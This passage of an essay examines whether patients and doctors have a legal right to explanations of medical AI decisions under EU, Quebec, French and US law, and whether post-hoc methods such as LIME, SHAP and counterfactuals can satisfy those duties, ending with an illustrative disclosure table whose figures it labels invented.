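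### What doctors must be able to understand

For most diagnostic devices, the AI Act requires explanations for the hospital and its staff, not the patient. Under Article 13, the provider, usually the manufacturer, must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks and, where applicable, any capabilities that help explain its output. Article 13 mostly requires an explanation of the model and does not clearly require a reason for each patient's score.

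Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The article mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account, but a heatmap that made doctors defer more to a wrong output would undermine human oversight.

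Even these duties do not apply to some devices. Under guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG (2025), the higher-risk classes of device count as high-risk, but many of the lowest-risk devices do not, nor do devices that a hospital makes for its own use under an exemption in the device rules. A hospital that trained its own pneumonia network under that exemption would not have to meet Articles 13 and 14, although its network could rely on a scanner marker as easily as a commercial network could.

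The rules for commercial devices may also change. During negotiations over the July amendment, the European Parliament proposed moving medical devices to a part of Annex I where most of the Act's requirements would not apply directly. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that AI devices would keep the high-risk label but escape any meaningful high-risk obligations. The final amendment left devices where they were but let the Commission limit requirements that duplicate the device rules.

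A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the medical device rules the main framework and limit how far the AI Act applies to devices. If it became law, patients would lose little under Article 86, which mostly doesn't cover medical devices. Doctors could lose the benefit of the duties in Articles 13 and 14, unless the device rules imposed similar ones.

### Quebec's exclusively automated decisions

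Quebec wrote a right to reasons specifically for health care. Section 65 of its health information law, known as Law 5, applies when a health or social services body uses the information it holds to make a decision "based exclusively on automated processing". The body must tell the patient that the decision was automated by the time it communicates the decision. If the patient asks, it must also disclose the information it used and "the reasons and the principal factors and parameters that led to the decision". The patient can have the information corrected and can put their case to a staff member able to review the decision.

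This is a more practical list than the GDPR's "meaningful information". It would give the man with the false entry what he needs: the entry, its role in the decision, and someone who can act on his complaint. But Noë and colleagues point out that, read literally, the section does not apply if a human reviews the decision. On that reading, it would not cover diagnostic aids, triage tools and telehealth assistants in everyday use.

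Some commentators suggest that if Quebec's courts followed the approach in SCHUFA, doctors might have to show that the software was not the pivotal factor. A doctor could do this by reaching her own diagnosis before looking at the output. The software would then save her little time, but she may also be less likely to defer to it.

Noë and colleagues conclude that the right to an explanation is either a performance to calm the public or too heavy a burden on doctors, with "no middle ground". They argue convincingly that a doctor who did not build the software can't be expected to explain its calculations. But others can share the burden. Article 13 of the AI Act requires the manufacturer to give the hospital the information it needs to interpret the output, and a law could also require the hospital to pass the relevant part on to the patient.

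Quebec doctors also have an older duty to inform patients about the nature, purpose and possible consequences of an examination or treatment. Noë and colleagues think this will probably require doctors to disclose their use of AI, whether or not the AI decided anything by itself. They compare using AI to ordering a blood test, which a doctor mentions without describing the chemistry. Under this duty, doctors must explain the clinical decision, including its risks and alternatives, but they don't have to explain the model.

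Other laws show that legislators can write a duty that still applies when a doctor is involved. France requires public bodies to explain administrative decisions taken "on the basis of an algorithmic treatment", a phrase that does not exclude human participation. Since 2021, France's public health code has also had a rule for medical devices that use machine learning. A health professional who uses one for prevention, diagnosis or treatment must make sure the patient knows about it and, where appropriate, about the resulting interpretation. The designers must make sure users can understand how the system works. In Canada, the federal bill that Babic and colleagues cited would have covered any technology that "assists or replaces" human judgement, but it lapsed in January 2025.

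### American law and the basis of a recommendation

American federal law has no general equivalent of these rights for patients, but explanation does affect which software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates as a medical device. Section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes some software that makes recommendations to health professionals from the definition of a device. One condition is that the professional must be able to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it when diagnosing or treating a patient.

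A developer who wants the exemption has to provide this information to the clinician, not the patient. Under the FDA's guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, reissued in January 2026, the developer should state the software's purpose and intended patients, identify the inputs, summarise the logic and supporting evidence in plain language, and point out relevant gaps in a patient's data. The FDA also considers urgent decisions a problem, because the doctor may not have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The 2026 version is more relaxed about software that offers a single recommendation. If only one is clinically appropriate and the software is otherwise exempt, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules.

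The statute's exemption from device regulation excludes software that analyses medical images, so the FDA treats a network that looks for pneumonia on X-rays as a device, however well its output can be explained. A program that applied a published guideline to a patient's temperature and blood results could qualify for the exemption if the doctor could check its reasoning.

The FDA's device rules may not apply to software that a doctor can check, but they do apply to networks that analyse images. The FDA reviews the evidence that such a network is safe and effective, and can authorise it even if it gives no reasons for its outputs. This is close to the view that hospitals should test models instead of explaining them. How much it protects patients depends on the quality of the evidence, which in 2021 usually did not have to include a clinical trial.

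State laws mostly require disclosure or a human decision-maker. Texas allows practitioners to use AI to help with diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it. California bars health insurers from using AI to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary, and requires a doctor or another qualified professional to make that decision. Insurers must also give clear clinical reasons for these refusals. Patients therefore get reasons for the decision, but not for any score the professional considered.

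The AI law that Colorado passed in 2024 came closest to the European approach. It required an organisation that made an adverse decision about services such as health care to state its principal reasons, explain how the AI contributed, and offer a chance to correct wrong data and appeal. It exempted many AI recommendations that take effect only when a health provider acts on them. The legislature postponed the law before it came into force, so a hospital would need to check which version now applies.

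### A prescription with no doctor beforehand

Laws that apply only to fully automated decisions used to have few clinical examples, but Utah now has one. In a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

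The legal position could change after the hundredth patient, even if the software stays the same. For the first 100, a physician can stop a prescription before it reaches the patient, so a careful review would make the decision partly human. After that, any review happens once the prescription has been issued, so it may correct a mistake but does not make the original decision partly human.

The table compares this later stage with a doctor who reads an X-ray and a pneumonia flag before treating a patient. For each rule, it shows whether the patient would probably have a right to an explanation, assuming both services operated where the rule applies.

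| Rule | Doctor reviews the X-ray and flag first | AI prescribes with no doctor beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Only if she relies so strongly on the score that it counts as the decision | Yes, if the prescription affects the patient significantly enough |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No, because the software is a device outside Annex III | No, unless its use appears in Annex III |
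| Quebec, section 65 | No, on a literal reading | Yes, if a health body makes the decision |
| US decision-support exemption | No, because it creates no right for patients | No, for the same reason |

The GDPR's requirement that a decision have significant effects could be hard to meet if the decision is about a mild acne cream. It would be easier to meet for a stronger drug, or if the software refused treatment to someone with severe acne. The result under Article 86 of the AI Act is the same whether or not a doctor was involved, because it depends on which list the software is on.

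Utah's pilot limits the harm from a bad decision by restricting which drugs the software can prescribe and reviewing results. Because only a sample is reviewed, the patient's ability to complain matters more. Suppose the software issues 400 prescriptions in a week, four of them wrong, and a physician checks 20 at random. She has about an 81% chance of seeing none of the four. A patient with an allergy who knew that the software had recorded none could correct the record that day.

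## Whether post-hoc explanations can meet the legal duties

A patient can correct a mistake in her record without knowing how the software works. Most post-hoc explanations are a less direct way to find that mistake, and a wrong explanation may lead her to challenge the wrong thing. Suppose the man whose notes contain the false entry "known pneumonia" receives a LIME explanation that lists his temperature as the main reason for his score. He checks his temperature, finds that the hospital recorded it correctly, and drops his complaint.

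That explanation does not describe the procedure the hospital "actually applied", as the CJEU requires for automated decisions, and the hospital may not know this. It can truthfully say that LIME ranked the patient's temperature first, but to say that his temperature affected the diagnosis, it would have to change the temperature and rerun the diagnostic model. Counterfactual explanations come from such runs, so they are the obvious candidates for meeting the duty.

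### Counterfactuals as legal explanations

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals with the GDPR in mind. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different result next time, and argued that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal workings. Without revealing the supplier's weights, a hospital can tell a patient that a different blood result would have changed her score. Anyone who can run the model can check this by entering the other result. Counterfactuals also match the court's suggestion of explaining how different data would have affected the outcome.

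Counterfactuals can also expose mistakes in the data. In Wachter and colleagues' diabetes example, a woman learns from a counterfactual which insulin reading would have changed the network's result. If she had a laboratory letter giving that same reading, she would know that the network had used a different one.

"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" proposes offering counterfactuals more widely than the law requires, for favourable as well as unfavourable decisions, and even where the decision was not solely automated. That would help some patients who have no right to an explanation under the GDPR because a doctor reviewed the software's output.

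However, the counterfactual a person receives depends on how the software measures closeness. Wachter and colleagues' law school network gave a below-average prediction for a Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28.0. They asked what would have produced an average prediction. With a simple squared distance, the answer was a grade average of 5.3, on a scale that normally stops at 4, and an exam score of 28.9. When they adjusted for how much each measure usually varies and added up the absolute changes, the grade average stayed at 3.3 and the exam score rose to 33.5. Both answers also changed the student's race to white. Both correctly describe how the network behaves, but only the second describes a student who could exist. In a hospital, the same technical choice could determine whether a patient's explanation cites his blood pressure or the false entry in his notes.

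### What a patient can dispute about an image

Wachter and colleagues wrote that counterfactual explanations needed more research before anyone could rely on them for images. A patient cannot act on an explanation that he would have been cleared if 400 pixels had been slightly darker.

Generators that alter images realistically, like those DeGrave and colleagues used to audit skin-cancer classifiers, produce pictures that people can understand. But these pictures may still give a patient nothing to contest. If a hospital shows a patient a version of his X-ray without the opacity and says that the network would not have flagged that version, he can't object that the opacity is a mistake in his record, because it is in the original X-ray.

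Counterfactuals are more useful when they concern how staff took the image. "On the fixed scanner, your score would have been 0.3" gives the man a reason to ask for another X-ray. He can also ask whether the image is his and whether the left and right labels are correct.

### An error somewhere nearby

Even a true and readable counterfactual may not show that a decision was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, work out what a person would have to show to get a decision overturned. Their examples are loans and exam cheating, but the argument carries over to diagnosis. For a patient i, they define

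the normatively correct decision: d\*(i) = y, where y is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not

the epistemically correct decision: d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

the actual decision: d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Here p(x) is the true probability of disease for patients with features x, and τ is the threshold for flagging a patient. The model has only an estimate of that probability, p̂, and the recorded features, x̃, either of which may be wrong. If 80 of every 100 patients with certain features have pneumonia and τ is 0.5, flagging all 100 is epistemically correct, although 20 of them don't have pneumonia.

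Suppose a model flags a woman whose temperature is 38.0°C, and a counterfactual shows that it would not have flagged her at 37.9°C. Her doctor is sure that two patients this similar should get the same result. If the doctor is right, the model is wrong about one of them, but the error could be in the result for the imaginary patient at 37.9°C, who should also have been flagged. The woman has found an error near her case without showing that her own flag was a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues call her decision "somewhere contestable" and point out that most models make errors somewhere.

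LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. Suppose its linear surrogate shows the pneumonia score rising by 0.02 for each extra percentage point of oxygen in the blood, when doctors would expect it to fall. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the model's probabilities must then be wrong somewhere nearby, as long as the doctors are right and the surrogate fits well enough. Its average squared error has to be smaller than the variance of the oxygen term. If the oxygen values LIME tries have a standard deviation of 2 points, that variance is

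(0.02 × 2)² = 0.0016

so the surrogate's typical error must be below 0.04. Even then, the model's error may be too small to move any patient across the threshold. The proof also assumes that LIME varies each feature independently of the others. Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about anchor rules.

### Evidence that could overturn a diagnosis

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that could do more. One is disagreement among equally good models. Developers could train 20 pneumonia networks in the same way, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random starting weights. If 13 flag a patient's X-ray and seven do not, at least seven must be wrong about what the image warrants, whichever answer is correct. If the hospital's network is no better than the others, the chance that it is wrong about this patient is therefore at least

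min(13/20, 7/20) = 0.35

The figure is an estimate, and with few networks it tends to be too low. A split like this would be a good reason to have a second radiologist read the X-ray. Agreement among the networks would be much less informative, since all 20 could have learned the same scanner marker.

The most practical way for a patient to challenge a decision is to show that the input data is incorrect. If a patient's record wrongly lists pneumonia, he can prove that he never had it, and the hospital can delete the entry and run the model again. If the model no longer flags him, the hospital can keep its original decision only by arguing that its model is unreliable. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend showing people the data about them and letting them try a limited number of alternative inputs.

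The model may also have overlooked evidence that it was never designed to use. Suppose a network gives a woman an 80% chance of pneumonia because of an opacity, and she brings an X-ray from five years ago that shows the same opacity. Such an old image might exist for 5% of similar patients with pneumonia and 60% of those without it, whose opacities are mostly scars. The odds of pneumonia fall from 4 to 1 to

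4 × 0.05 / 0.60 = 1/3

which is a probability of 25%. The network was right about what today's image warranted, but a doctor with both images should reach a different conclusion. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using extra evidence can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the probabilities are accurate both with and without it. Medicine suits this kind of challenge better than lending does, because a patient can often have another test.

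They argue that the GDPR already gives people some right to all this evidence. The regulation lets people express their point of view, which could include submitting an old X-ray, and the "meaningful information" it requires could include trying other inputs. Their argument is weaker for disagreement among models, because the court asked for the procedure actually applied, and the hospital did not apply the other 19 networks.

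### Questions the patient chooses

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, by Huang and Grote, sets a lower standard. It counts information as useful for contesting a decision if it shows a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, even if it would not overturn the decision by itself. The woman with the borderline temperature might have enough information to meet this standard. But Huang and Grote doubt that one automatically chosen counterfactual will often be the one a patient needs.

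Counterfactuals reveal discrimination better than they reveal other kinds of error, provided somebody asks about the right features. Suppose a model refuses a man dialysis, and changing only his postcode or only his insurer would not change the decision, but changing both would. Checking each feature separately would miss the problem. With five features that should not affect the decision, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations to check, and more if a feature has more than two possible values.

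Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find mistakes in a patient's data because they reveal a mistake only if they happen to include the incorrect entry. Showing the patient the record is simpler.

Post-hoc explanations can also reveal that a general pattern does not fit a particular person. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, who is vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have predicted this if he ate meat. The link is plausible because vegan diets often contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, and his body tends to hold too much iron. He can argue that the pattern does not apply to him, but only if he knows enough about iron, anaemia and his own condition. Even then, the prediction may still be correct, because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue.

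Huang and Grote would let people put their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the subject and the law. They would limit the number of questions because the answers could help someone copy the model or infer private information about others. The proposal assumes a fully automated decision, but it might be easier to carry out in a hospital than in a bank. A doctor could act as the case worker and run the questions, so the patient would not need access to the model, though this would take up the doctor's time.

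### When the hospital has something to lose

Letting patients choose the questions also limits a hospital's ability to select a convenient answer. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, where everyone wants the most helpful explanation, from adversarial ones, where the party giving the explanation may have to defend the decision. It places medical diagnosis on the cooperative side "to a degree". A company that makes skin cancer detection software, for example, wants to help the doctors who use it.

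After a missed diagnosis, a refused treatment or a negligence claim, a hospital may have a reason to prefer one explanation over another. Suppose a model diagnoses a man with pneumonia based on an opacity in his lung and a marker left on the image by the scanner. SHAP could rank the opacity first when it compares him with the average patient, but the marker first when it compares him with a patient who has neither feature. Both calculations are correct, but a hospital accused of treating him because of the scanner marker would prefer the comparison with the average patient.

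Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods unavoidably give a model's owner discretion over how its decisions are explained. An outsider can at best check that an explanation is consistent with the decision, and anyone with enough access to do more would learn more by testing the model's decisions directly. They conclude that a society unwilling to allow the owner any discretion should forbid black boxes and require interpretable or otherwise constrained models. Their technical argument covers tabular data, not images, but developers of image models also choose among explanation methods and baselines.

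A hospital could reduce the problem by committing to one method and one baseline before any dispute arises, but it would have to choose the method. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, scored ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness, stability and brevity, and weighted the scores by how strongly they thought each article of the AI Act required the property. For Article 86, SHAP came first with 0.80 out of 1. Their formula gives 0.40 for LIME and 0.67 for DiCE, which generates counterfactuals. DiCE scored 4 out of 5 for brevity but only 1 for stability, because its counterfactuals can change from run to run.

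These scores are a poor guide to what explanation a patient should receive. ChatGPT drafted them, and Sovrano and colleagues changed every one using their own judgement. They found that moderate changes to the legal weights did not alter the rankings, but they kept the scores fixed in that check. They gave SHAP full marks for including all the features that matter and no others, although correct SHAP values may not show how a different blood result would change the output. DiCE's instability is less serious than it looks, because two different counterfactuals can both be true. The ranking leaves out Grad-CAM, which hospitals are more likely to encounter with scans. Article 86 also does not cover most diagnostic devices. Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that a high score does not prove legal compliance.

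### Justifying the decision or disclosing the software's role

A patient may have little use for any of these technical methods. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that they were built for developers and that giving consumers the raw results creates a "regulatory fiction", in which an organisation formally complies but the consumer learns nothing useful. He writes about credit scoring and compares a bank to a judge who consults an expert. Even if the judge nearly always follows the expert, she can't justify her ruling just by saying that the expert decided. She isn't expected to describe the activity of her neurons, but she has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them.

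A doctor could give a similar justification by citing the man's fever, the opacity and a treatment guideline. The man could then check his temperature, ask another radiologist about the opacity and question whether the guideline applies to him. This would probably help him more than a heatmap. But the justification could be sound and still omit the scanner marker that caused the flag. The omission would matter most if the flag had moved him ahead of other patients or persuaded a doctor who was unsure. Górski's proposal doesn't let a hospital avoid this problem, because he reads the right to explanation as covering both a technical explanation and a legal justification. He also suggests that language models, supported by logical rules, could draft the justifications. In a hospital, someone would have to compare each draft with what the doctor recorded.

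Rodriguez (2026), in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, proposes a less demanding duty to tell patients when AI has moved from being a background tool to playing a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision. The rule would not require a technical explanation, and patients could not use it to veto the AI or insist on a purely human reading. It would add to American informed consent law, which requires doctors to disclose facts that a reasonable patient would consider important. Courts already treat it as relevant that a different surgeon operated, that a trainee took part or that the hospital sent a scan elsewhere for reading.

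A hospital could truthfully comply with this rule even if nobody understood the network, which is a considerable advantage over a duty to give reasons. The difficulty is deciding when the software's part is meaningful. A program that only reorders the radiologist's list may seem like a background tool, but a patient it places last could wait hours longer. Knowing that AI took part might also lead the man with the false entry to ask questions, but it would not tell him which entry to correct.

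### A disclosure for one X-ray

A hospital could combine these proposals in a short document, stating how sure it is of each claim. Suppose a network flagged another man's portable chest X-ray and his doctor then prescribed antibiotics for pneumonia. The figures below are invented.

| Statement | Status | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The network gave the X-ray a score of 0.90. The hospital flags scores of 0.50 or more. | Known | The software's log |
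| The network used the image and nothing from the patient's notes. | Known | The log and the supplier's specification |
| The doctor recorded an opacity in the lower right lung before she saw the flag. She gave the opacity, a fever of 39°C and a blood test as her reasons for prescribing antibiotics. | Known | Her notes, which show what she wrote but perhaps not everything that influenced her |
| When staff painted out the scanner's text marker and ran the network again, the score was 0.42. | Known | The log of the second run |
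| An X-ray from the fixed scanner would also have scored below 0.50. | Estimated | The second run, although a painted-out marker may not have the same effect as a different scanner |
| About 60% of patients here with flagged portable X-rays have pneumonia. | Estimated | 120 of 200 such patients last year (95% confidence interval 53% to 67%) |
| The chance that the network is wrong about what this image warrants is at least 20%. | Estimated | Of 20 equally accurate versions, 16 flagged the X-ray and four did not |
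| What the network detected in the opacity, if anything | Unknown | A heatmap is bright there but does not identify a feature |
| Whether the doctor would have prescribed antibiotics without the flag | Unknown | She recorded the opacity first but saw the flag before prescribing |

The patient can use several of these statements. If his temperature was never 39°C, he can say so. The second run gives him a reason to ask for another X-ray on the fixed scanner once he is well enough to walk there. The 60% figure means that the flag leaves considerable doubt, so he may want to know what the blood test added.

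The document should state that it is not known whether the network recognised pneumonia in the patient's lung or whether the doctor would have treated him anyway, because he might otherwise assume both. Replacing these statements with the heatmap would make the document more convincing, but the hospital would have no evidence for what the heatmap seemed to show.

Most of the table would take little work to produce, because the log and the doctor's notes already exist and the second run might take a few minutes. The supplier would have to train the 20 versions of the network, and is unlikely to do so unless a regulator or a large customer insists.
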